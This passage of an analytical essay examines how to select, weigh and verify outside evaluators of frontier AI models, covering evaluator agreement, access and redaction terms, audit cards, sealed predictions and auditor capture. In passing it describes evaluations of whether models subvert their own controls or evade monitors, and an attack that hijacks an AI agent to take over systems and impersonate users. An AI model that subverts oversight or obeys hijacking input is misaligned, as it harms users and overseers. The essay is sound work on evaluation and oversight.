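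Throwing out dissenters raises agreement whether or not they were wrong. In this project, the people who remained agreed fairly well with each other, and so did the models, but the two groups' final labels matched on only about 36% of tweets. Labels shuffled at random in the same proportions would have matched on about 46%. On the roughly 64% of tweets where the groups differed, at least one group was wrong, and neither group's internal agreement shows which. Yu and colleagues then studied the reasons for the disagreements and discarded the tweets they couldn't resolve.

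The screening rule in *Auto-Features* that flagged nobody failed for a different reason. Too few items had been labelled by more than one person. This happened in only 108 tasks, which gave 118 pairs of labels across 40 annotator identities, or about six comparisons each. Anyone comparing evaluators without an answer key has to plan for them to judge the same cases, and at Kurvers and colleagues' figure of 20 to 30 decisions, that means paying for a good deal of duplicate work.

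Some newer methods help a selector decide whether to weight the evaluators. To measure how unevenly the judges on a panel agree with each other, Ahn takes each judge's average correlation with the others, then divides the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. Across 60 random panels of AI judges, this figure had a correlation of 0.73 with the gain from weighting on one dataset and 0.61 on another. If the judges all agree with each other about equally, a plain average is enough. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid–Skene when several models label the same items and seem to have different biases, and describes an extension that accounts for differences in item difficulty.

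*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) addresses the reliability of a single panel decision rather than the average quality of AI judges, again without an answer key. This is closer to what the office needs, since it has one model to clear or reject. A small budget for obtaining real answers also helps. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) recommends spending such a budget on measuring every judge rather than on picking a smaller panel.

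### When to trust a lone dissenter

If a lone evaluator reports a failure that others can reproduce, the office should reproduce it, however many people missed it. The difficult cases are reported failures that nobody can reproduce.

Evaluators' hit rates and false alarm rates matter more than how many of them report a flaw. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a serious flaw. Five evaluators search it independently, and each has a 20% hit rate and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound models. Four find nothing and one reports a flaw. A majority vote would clear the model, but Bayes' rule puts the chance of a flaw at 79%, because these evaluators often miss flaws but rarely report one that isn't there. If each had a 50% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate, the same four-to-one split would put the chance at 25%.

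For yes/no judgements, the chance that a lone dissenter is right depends on how accurate the other evaluators are and how much their errors overlap. When A disagrees with both B and C, A is right 49% of the time if everyone's errors are independent, and 68% of the time if B and C share errors as described above. With those shared errors, a majority vote of the three is right on 83% of all cases, while A alone is right on 90%. With independent errors, the vote is only slightly more accurate than A.

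Findings from other fields are consistent with this. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* cites studies of visual perception and cancer diagnosis in which groups did worse than their best member when the members' abilities differed a lot. Mavandadi and colleagues ran simulations in which combining nine mediocre experts gave better results than any one of them, but they warn that the voice of an exceptional expert "may get drowned by the crowd". The simulated experts made independent errors, and the researchers say that nothing can correct a case that every expert gets wrong.

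The office usually won't know its evaluators' accuracy this precisely, but it can ask the dissenter what the others will have concluded and why. A dissenter who predicts the majority view correctly, and can name the evidence the others lack or have misread, is in the same position as the people who knew about Harrisburg. One who is surprised to be alone may just have made a mistake. Neither response proves who is right, but even an office without a biologist can take the named evidence to the other evaluators and see whether anyone changes their mind.

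### What AI evaluators have in common

All of this depends on how independent AI evaluators are, and they share more than the papers they read. Red-teamers learn from the same published attacks. If two assessment organisations both rely on the Virology Capabilities Test, and a high score on it is a poor guide to whether a novice could succeed, they will make the same mistake. Evaluators who use the same AI model to search long transcripts will miss whatever it misses.

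Shared funders are harder to trace, since evaluation reports have rarely disclosed who paid for the work, but the office can ask candidates directly. Its form should cover where each candidate trained, who has employed and funded them in recent years, and which test sets, tools and AI models they use. The office should treat two candidates with nearly the same answers as closer to one evaluator than two.

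Evaluators can agree because they are both right. Two AI models from different companies checked 1,445 links in the Auto-Features data, and one rejected 1.5% of them and the other 2.3%. Both rejected the same 17, when chance would have produced an overlap of less than one, and all 17 links were wrong. Overlapping findings are therefore not a bad sign in themselves, and an office needs to know instead whether evaluators overlook the same things.

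The office can plant flaws to measure how often two candidates miss the same ones. Suppose each finds 14 of 20 planted flaws. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about two of the flaws. If they both miss five, the pair together misses 25% of flaws instead of the 9% expected if their misses were independent. With a 30% chance of a flaw beforehand, a clean report from one candidate lowers the chance to about 11%. A second clean report from the other lowers it only to about 10%, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. The office would do better to pair one of the two with a weaker candidate who finds only half of the planted flaws but whose misses are unrelated, because two clean reports would then leave a 6% chance of a flaw.

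## Choose evaluators whose evidence must stay secret

The biology office's staff can compare evaluators' answers, plant flaws and question a dissenter because they are allowed to read everything the evaluators write. People outside the office will see only the evaluators' names and their conclusion, such as "this model gives a novice no serious help". They can't check the conclusion, so they have to judge the evaluators, the terms the evaluators worked under, and whoever else saw the evidence and could have objected.

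If the office is choosing between two candidates of about equal skill, and only one may describe what the AI company kept from them, that candidate would serve the public better. Readers who know a report's limits can adjust how much they trust it, but with the other candidate's report they would have to guess the limits.

### What outsiders can still check

The dangerous questions, the model's answers and the company's training methods may have to stay secret. The conditions under which evaluators worked rarely need to be secret, and some of them affect how much a null finding can be trusted.

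A clean report is weaker evidence when the evaluator could examine only part of the system. Suppose an evaluator finds 70% of the serious flaws in whatever it examines. If it examines the whole system, a clean report lowers a 30% chance of a serious flaw to about 11%. But if the company opened only part of the system, and 40% of serious flaws would lie in that part, the evaluator would find only 28% of them overall, and a clean report would lower the chance only to about 24%. Outsiders don't know the 40% figure, but they can tell from an honest description of the scope that it is below 100%.

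Time and staff matter for the same reason. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated on site for six days in all and left much of the reading to AI agents. That is at most 18 person-days on site, a figure readers can weigh without seeing the logs.

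The right to publish is easy to underrate. Suppose a company hires three evaluators with independent 70% hit rates and may block any report it dislikes. If a reader sees one clean report and doesn't know about the other two evaluators, the chance of a flaw is about 22%, compared with 11% if the company had hired only one evaluator, because a flawed model will get at least one clean report from the three about two times in three. If the reader knows there were three evaluators, the two missing reports are a warning. A company that can block reports should therefore at least announce every evaluator it hires.

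Outsiders can also count redactions and sort them by kind. Removing a test question about a pathogen protects the public and usually takes away little that the reader needs, but without the figures behind a conclusion, the reader has to trust the evaluator.

All these facts come from the evaluator or the company, so it helps when both publish an account. OpenAI describes its outside evaluators' access as deep. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory and one of these evaluators, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Both descriptions may be true, but Transluce's is much more useful.

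### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, it is setting up three tiers of access:

- First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Second-tier evaluators see more and publish without approval. Anthropic may redact, and they may challenge the redactions in public.
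- Third-tier evaluators get access like an employee's, with similar publication rights to the second tier.

Only METR was in the third tier at the announcement. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they conclude about risks, incidents or the company's practices. But it can require redactions in narrow categories, which Clubic says the agreement sets in advance.

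SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and has published a pilot review of the previous one. This work is the closest to the biology office's question, but SecureBio has the weakest right to publish it. Anthropic says it will consider strengthening that right once the review is done. Anthropic has announced the review, so readers will at least notice if it never appears.

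Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its substitute is deep access for a few outsiders. It compares these outsiders to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect.

Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but that it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. An evaluator who judges the monitors may need these details, because an architecture that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would leave less for monitors to read. A person familiar with the laboratories' past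 dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

The METR team also works separately from the rest of METR, and according to Clubic, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see its work. This separation protects Anthropic, but it prevents most of METR from checking a conclusion that carries METR's name. A reader who trusts the conclusion because of METR's earlier reports is relying on the judgement of the team's six members, and should want to know who they are.

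A team of six may be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents. A small team that must also design its own tests will leave some of them unread. Krell still prefers the arrangement to none, and another security executive in the article calls it the best news of the week. Krell's objection matters most when the team finds nothing, because a serious incident is just as real if the team had time to read only a tenth of the files.

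### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would get employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each on different terms.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who build them, has the most detailed published brief. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. The team will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. It will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

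UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get relevant code and training results, including the models' reasoning, and be able to query intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to its intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

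| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator examines | Main limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged material or, usually, architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may contest publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | First-tier access | Needs approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Agreed models and periods; staff contacts whom OpenAI approves | Two reports; OpenAI may redact evidence |
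| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run only; a second study awaits agreement | Independent, subject to redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The company's own alignment tests | Six weeks, a handful of models | Own report, subject to redaction; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Serves mainly OpenAI's researchers | Publishes what it learns as work proceeds |

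METR appears twice in the table, but "METR assessed the company" would mean something quite different in each row. At OpenAI, it can set its own priorities, but only within a single reinforcement learning run, in which the model learned from rewards for good results. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. The run is the largest, so it is a sensible place to look first, but a clean result there would be little evidence about the others.

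Transluce's terms are the easiest to judge because it has published so many of them. Its staff may ask OpenAI for more access as they work, and Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings, so it can notice if the public version misrepresents them, though it is part of OpenAI's own governance. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are fair grounds, but a company could use the same power to exclude the investigator most likely to cause it trouble. It would help if evaluators published how many of their staff a company had rejected.

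The two most consequential rules concern internal-only models and conversations with employees. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn only about models it can already query. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

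Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this, and can publish it if OpenAI does. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records, but only if they fall within its agreed scope. Otherwise it may publish only that OpenAI declined to attest to something, and how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing gossip as fact, but it also gives the company a say over the kind of evidence that outsiders find hardest to get any other way.

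OpenAI's critics think the agreements break Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate. thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which METR may report on at Anthropic.

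thezvi also quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed and who regard the terms as a retreat. By thezvi's account, the ostensible reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, and the episode may make other staff more guarded with evaluators. If so, an evaluator who hears nothing alarming in interviews has learned less than it seems.

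OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company links the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that AI companies signed in September. These are reasonable points about a first attempt, but they don't explain why the company promised more in September than it delivered in November.

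EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale researchers think the limits on Apollo's access could leave it unable to reach a definite finding. Apollo has promised to list the questions it couldn't assess. Readers should treat a long list as information about the access, not as mild reassurance about the models.

Both companies' arrangements are still far from what researchers have asked for. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, recommends continuous assessment, which arrangements of six weeks and four months do not provide. It also recommends detailed reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalating concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned before the pilot that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings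 have little influence on decisions.

### What a note about redactions is worth

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but the statement means METR could not hide its reliance on redacted evidence just by leaving it unmentioned. It would have to lie, and staff at the four rival companies would be in a position to notice.

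Readers learn more from an evaluator's approval of redactions if that evaluator sometimes objects to them. In 2025 METR judged the redactions in an Anthropic pilot risk report justified on balance and accurately marked. In November 2026 it said that Anthropic had cut most of the evidence METR found most informative. If METR approved of redactions every time, readers would learn nothing from its approval.

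METR's reviews show other good habits. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether the public reasons for them held up. It also tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions, so that a sceptical reader can set those conclusions aside and see what remains. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material METR used: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

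METR published that review alongside its original version, with an appendix on the differences. This lets outsiders look for signs that the evaluator softened its judgement after hearing from the company, which they usually can't do. A change doesn't prove pressure, since the company may have corrected a mistake or improved its own report, but readers can compare the change with the reasons given for it.

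Companies need a different kind of assurance, that an evaluator won't leak confidential information. METR (2026) describes its precautions, which include allowing logins only from approved devices and limiting each researcher to transcripts from models they have permission to see. This description doesn't show whether the controls would withstand an attempt to break them. A selector who will share dangerous biological information with an evaluator should ask whether anyone has tested its controls in this way.

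### Audit cards

Readers have to search for such notes, and an evaluator who says nothing about redactions attracts no attention. An audit card is a standard form that sets out the conditions of an evaluation in one place. Staufer and colleagues proposed it in a 2025 paper, which groups the information under six headings. The biology office could keep every question and answer secret and still publish a card like this one, whose entries are invented.

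| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who evaluated | Three virologists and two red-teamers; each virologist got at least 38 of 50 known-answer cases right |
| Scope | Version 2 of the model, text only; no test of whether a novice could complete the laboratory work |
| Method | 300 answers to questions written by the virologists; two people judged each answer |
| Access and resources | Six weeks; no permission to retrain the model; company refused one of four requests, for training data |
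| Integrity of the process | Company saw the draft and requested nine redactions; office accepted seven, all of test content |
| Review | A second team judged 30 answers again and disagreed on two |

The best argument for a standard card is that it makes gaps visible. An evaluator negotiating with a company can point to the form, and if the company won't let them fill in "access refused", readers will see the blank. Cards also make evaluations comparable. Transluce has said its report will use a similar standard, AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum.

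A weak evaluator can still fill in a perfect card, though, and a skilled one may describe good work badly. Naming the virologists could expose them to people who want their knowledge, and a detailed list of what nobody tested would help an attacker. The office can instead describe people by their qualifications and test scores, and describe gaps in general terms. The last row matters most because outsiders still have to trust that the entries are true.

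### Sealed predictions

An evaluator can prove today that it has made a prediction without revealing what the prediction is. The tool is a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives an unrelated string. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to write a different file that matches it. The office could use it as follows:

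1. Each evaluator writes down a probability for each question, with a deadline and a rule for settling the answer.
2. They add a long random string to the file. Without it, an outsider who guessed the wording could hash all 101 whole-number percentages and see which one matched.
3. They hash the file and publish the result somewhere that other people date and copy, such as a newspaper.
4. After the deadline they publish the file. Anyone can hash it, confirm that it matches, and score the predictions.

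Sealing is useful for predictions that would be dangerous to announce, such as a prediction that outsiders will defeat a model's biology safeguards within 90 days. Sealing also prevents candidate evaluators from copying one another's predictions.

An evaluator could cheat by sealing many files and opening only the one that proves correct. Five yes/no questions have 32 possible sets of answers, so sealing a file for each set would guarantee that one was entirely right. The office should keep a public, numbered list of hashes, allow one file per evaluator, and count a file that nobody opens on time as a failure.

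An evaluator can use the same method for a secret report by publishing a hash of the full text when the redacted version comes out. Anyone who later gets the full text can then confirm that it hasn't been changed. The evaluator can also hash each paragraph with its own random string and publish all the hashes. It can then release one paragraph years later and prove that the paragraph was in the original.

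A hash proves when a text existed but doesn't show whether the text is true. Outsiders can only check predictions about things that later become public, and the judgement that matters most to the office may concern something that never does. They therefore have to assume that an evaluator who is good at predicting which safeguards will be broken is also good at judging secret evidence about biology.

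### A second evaluator with clearance

A second evaluator who is cleared to see the evidence can check the secret judgements directly. Repeating all the work would be expensive, but a sample may be enough:

1. The first evaluator numbers every record of the work, including the dull ones, and publishes a hash of the list, so that awkward records can't vanish later.
2. Someone independent of both evaluators draws the sample with numbers that nobody could foresee, such as the next national lottery result.
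3. The second evaluator judges the sampled records without seeing the first one's verdicts. The office mixes in a few known-answer cases to check that the second evaluator is paying attention.
4. The office counts the disagreements, has both evaluators explain them, and publishes the count.

Suppose one evaluator has judged 300 answers, and a second, who notices 80% of wrong verdicts, rechecks a sample of 30. If 10% of the verdicts are wrong, the second evaluator has about a 90% chance of finding at least one error. If only 2% are wrong, the chance is about 40%. Sampling is therefore good at exposing careless work but poor at finding the one missed answer that might matter most. The office can improve the odds by drawing most of the sample from answers the first evaluator called harmless, since the errors it fears are harmful answers judged harmless.

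Judging the old records again also doesn't repeat the search, and the records won't include attacks the first team never thought of. The second evaluator needs a few days to try its own attacks, with the same access to the model, before reading what the first team tried.

Outsiders must still trust that the list was complete, that the two evaluators don't share blind spots, and that whoever granted the second clearance didn't pick a friend. A second evaluator from a different organisation, with different training and tools, makes all of this easier to believe. Companies may resist, because each extra person who sees the evidence could leak it.

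### Harmless stand-ins

An evaluator can also demonstrate its method in public on a model that isn't secret. The office could ask an outside laboratory to train a hidden fault into an open-weight model, such as a habit of giving novices subtly wrong advice about growing yeast. The evaluator's staff would then investigate the model with the same tools, hours and kind of access they had for the secret work. They would publish everything, including dead ends, and anyone could download the model and rerun the tests.

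Outsiders would learn how thorough the team is, how it handles uncertainty, and whether it raises false alarms. They would have to trust that the same people did both jobs and tried equally hard on the secret one, even though people behave differently when they know others are watching. The skill would also have to carry over from yeast to pathogens. The breast-screening studies found only a loose link between test scores and real performance, even though the test images closely resembled the real ones.

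Transluce's agreement may unintentionally create something like a stand-in for its secret evaluations. Transluce can publish only on released models, so outsiders will be able to test some of its findings themselves. If those findings hold up, readers will have more reason to trust what Transluce tells the board committee about internal models, though they will never see those reports.

### Government testers

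Government bodies can hold clearances that private evaluators lack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes voluntary work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. The work includes tests of chemical, biological and cyber abilities and joint attempts to break safeguards against biological misuse.

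CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows what such testers can do and why a second look matters. Its team found two new security vulnerabilities, and at first thought them useless to an attacker because of other protections in the product. On further analysis, the team combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combination worked about half the time, and could let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

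This account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success. The agreements are also voluntary, so a company can decide how much to show. With a government tester, the public relies on an agency's candour instead of a company's, and a government that wants its own AI industry to prosper may be reluctant to announce bad news about it. There is some evidence of candour from the UK institute, which published the results of a game in which investigators classified only one model in five correctly.

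Even an honest agency may have tested a different model from the one people use. The company can hash the file containing the model's learned parameters, and the agency can record the hash of the file it tested. If the company later releases the model for download, anyone can check whether the hashes match. If the model runs only on the company's servers, someone with access to them has to make the comparison.

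## Decide who picks and pays the evaluator

Outsiders who can't read the evidence can still ask who chose the evaluator and who pays them. In AI, the company under evaluation usually chooses the evaluator and often pays some of the cost. Other industries work the same way. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write that in every audit market they know of, the audited party hires its own auditor.

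### How being hired bends a judgement

A company can get a lenient evaluation from an honest evaluator. Evaluators differ in how much evidence they need before they call a model dangerous, and a company that has read their earlier reports can hire the one who needs the most. Suppose half of all evaluators mistakenly clear 10% of dangerous models and the other half clear 30%. If the biology office picked evaluators at random, they would clear 20% of dangerous models on average. A company that knew each evaluator's record could raise that to 30% by hiring only from the second half.

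This kind of shopping influences evaluators before anyone hires them. Duflo and colleagues point out that auditors can win business by becoming known for leniency. They can also charge less than careful rivals, because a client who only wants a pass doesn't need expensive measurements.

An evaluator may fear losing its client. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a system of outside audits for the leading AI companies. They warn that a fee unconnected to the result doesn't remove this fear, because the evaluator may still expect future work or access to depend on pleasing the company. This also applies to nonprofits that take no fee, because they need the company's permission to examine its next model.

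Close contact may bias people even when no money is at stake. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Embedded evaluators are at particular risk because they spend weeks or months among the people they are judging.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. This happened even though audit teams needed relevant degrees and fresh certification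 every two years, a firm could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules for two years:

1. A lottery chose each plant's auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
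3. Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles from their boilers, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit under the old rules and about 5% under the new ones. Some misreporting continued under the new rules, with 39% of auditors' particle readings falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same group of plants.

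Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported more pollution when the lottery had assigned them than when the plant had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. Similarly, an evaluator who earned an honest record while a foundation was paying may behave differently once an AI company pays. The office should ask who chose and who paid the evaluator for each report in a track record.

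Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 0.11 to 0.14 after capping the most extreme readings. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

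The experiment introduced the reforms together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The clearest clue is that reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Duflo and colleagues caution that two years is a short time, and that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### Which parts AI evaluation can copy

A central fund is the easiest part to copy, but it may achieve little alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody re-checks the work, a plant can pay the auditor on the side. If the plant still chooses the auditor, one known for leniency will get work whatever the re-checks show. And an auditor chosen by lottery but paid too little will skip the measurements.

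A lottery needs several candidates, and AI has few evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people at specialised nonprofits and government institutes worked full-time on evaluating the most advanced AI, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. These groups also specialise, so a lottery for the biology office's question might have only three or four entrants. Evaluators need time to learn a company's systems, and where this takes long, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year.

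Re-checking is the hardest part to copy. Anyone with the right instruments can measure a chimney again, and a second team can rerun an evaluator's tests if the company keeps the exact version of the model. But when an evaluator reports finding no flaws, there is nothing to measure again. The re-checker has to search for flaws independently, or the office has to plant some for the evaluator to find. The office should also choose a re-checker who does not sell evaluations, just as the colleges did not sell these audits. A competitor might be harsh to win the client, or lenient in the hope that its rival will return the favour.

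The office should pay evaluators for accuracy only on judgements that someone can check. On the rest, it could pay them only for agreeing with each other, as peer prediction does, which rewards collusion.

Penalties also mattered in Gujarat, where plants had a reason to clean up because the regulator could cut off their electricity. Similarly, a truthful report about an AI model will change little unless somebody can delay the model's release or make the company fix it.

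### Why reputation did not save the credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the few firms that dominated the market gave top ratings to large amounts of debt backed by risky mortgages, and they had to downgrade much of it when homeowners stopped paying. They failed badly even though, as large firms with famous names, they had more to lose than smaller, little-known ones.

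Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies that suggest the business relationship is one cause of bad ratings. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of CDOs, investments that bundle many loans together. The agency's internal surveillance team judged the CDOs more accurately than the team with closer ties to the business, and the gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies that issue the debt and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by issuers probably had more business at stake. Some bad ratings, though, were probably honest mistakes about how many mortgages could fail at once.

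Reputation can restrain evaluators only if their errors come to light. The credit rating agencies' errors did, but only after the agencies had collected fees for years. Financial rules also relied on ratings, so issuers had to buy them even if investors doubted their quality. The same could happen in AI if a law or contract requires "an external auditor" without setting a standard for the auditor's work. Reputation probably restrains AI evaluators even less than it did the rating agencies, because a mistaken verdict on a model may never come to light.

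The first study also suggests asking any assessment organisation whether the people who negotiate with the AI company also write the verdict. Different people should do these two jobs.

### What a report is worth when the evaluator may be captured

A selector who suspects capture can give the report less weight instead of discarding it. Suppose a sound evaluator says "low risk" for 95% of low-risk models and 20% of high-risk ones. That report is 4.75 times as likely (95 divided by 20) if the model is low-risk than if it is high-risk, and this ratio is the report's weight. A captured evaluator says "low risk" every time, so its report has a weight of 1 and provides no evidence about the model's risk.

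The office can't tell which kind of evaluator it has, and puts the chance of capture at 30%. It should then expect a "low risk" verdict for 96.5% of low-risk models (0.7 × 95% + 30%) and 44% of high-risk ones (0.7 × 20% + 30%). The weight of that verdict drops to 96.5 / 44, or about 2.2. The last column of the table assumes that 30% of such models are high-risk.

| Chance of capture | Weight of "low risk" | Chance that the model is high-risk after a "low risk" report |
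|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.75 | 8% |
| 10% | 3.4 | 11% |
| 30% | 2.2 | 16% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 21% |
| 100% | 1 | 30% |

The possibility of capture doesn't weaken a "high risk" report, because a captured evaluator never gives one. A sound evaluator reports "high risk" for 80% of high-risk models and 5% of low-risk ones, which gives the report a weight of 16. With a 30% chance of capture, those figures fall to 56% and 3.5%, and the weight is still 16. The office will receive fewer warnings, but each one still raises the chance that the model is high risk from 30% to 87%.

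Hiring a second evaluator helps only if the causes of capture differ. If two evaluators each have an unrelated 30% chance of capture, two "low risk" reports have a combined weight of about 4.8, about the same as one report from an evaluator known to be sound. If the company picked both, so that either both are captured or neither is, the combined weight is only 2.8.

The 30% is a guess, and the true figure depends on who chose the evaluator. Suppose five evaluators are eligible and each has a 30% chance of being captured. If the company knows which ones are, it can hire a captured evaluator unless all five are sound, which happens 17% of the time. The weight of "low risk" then falls to about 1.15, so the report provides almost no evidence. If a lottery chooses among the same five, the weight is 2.2. The company might reasonably object to a particular evaluator on security grounds, so the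 office could let it strike one name before the draw. Even if the company struck a sound evaluator, the chance of drawing a captured one would rise only from 30% to about 37%.

### The White House Accord's auditors

The United States has made outside auditors part of its AI policy but has not settled who picks them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results.

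The Accord is one page long and voluntary. As the National Law Review points out, it creates no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, what an auditor has to test or whether anyone must publish the results. It also gives the government no role in selecting or approving auditors, so a company may choose and pay its own.

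On 3 December the White House added dates to the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes its statement that the companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". They are also to form the internal team and announce a plan for technical controls by that date. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committees meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

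Four weeks is a short time to find an evaluator, agree on access and sign a contract. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators, so they could meet the deadline with little extra effort. A company without one will be tempted to hire whoever is available. The deadline also comes before the standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to assess, so the first auditors may have to help decide what counts as good enough.

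The word "auditor" is ambiguous. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN says that an "AI audit" may mean a review of a company's governance or a test for biased results, which are very different jobs. A firm that confirms a company has a procedure for biology testing may never have tested the model on biology itself.

### What audit firms, companies and sceptics want

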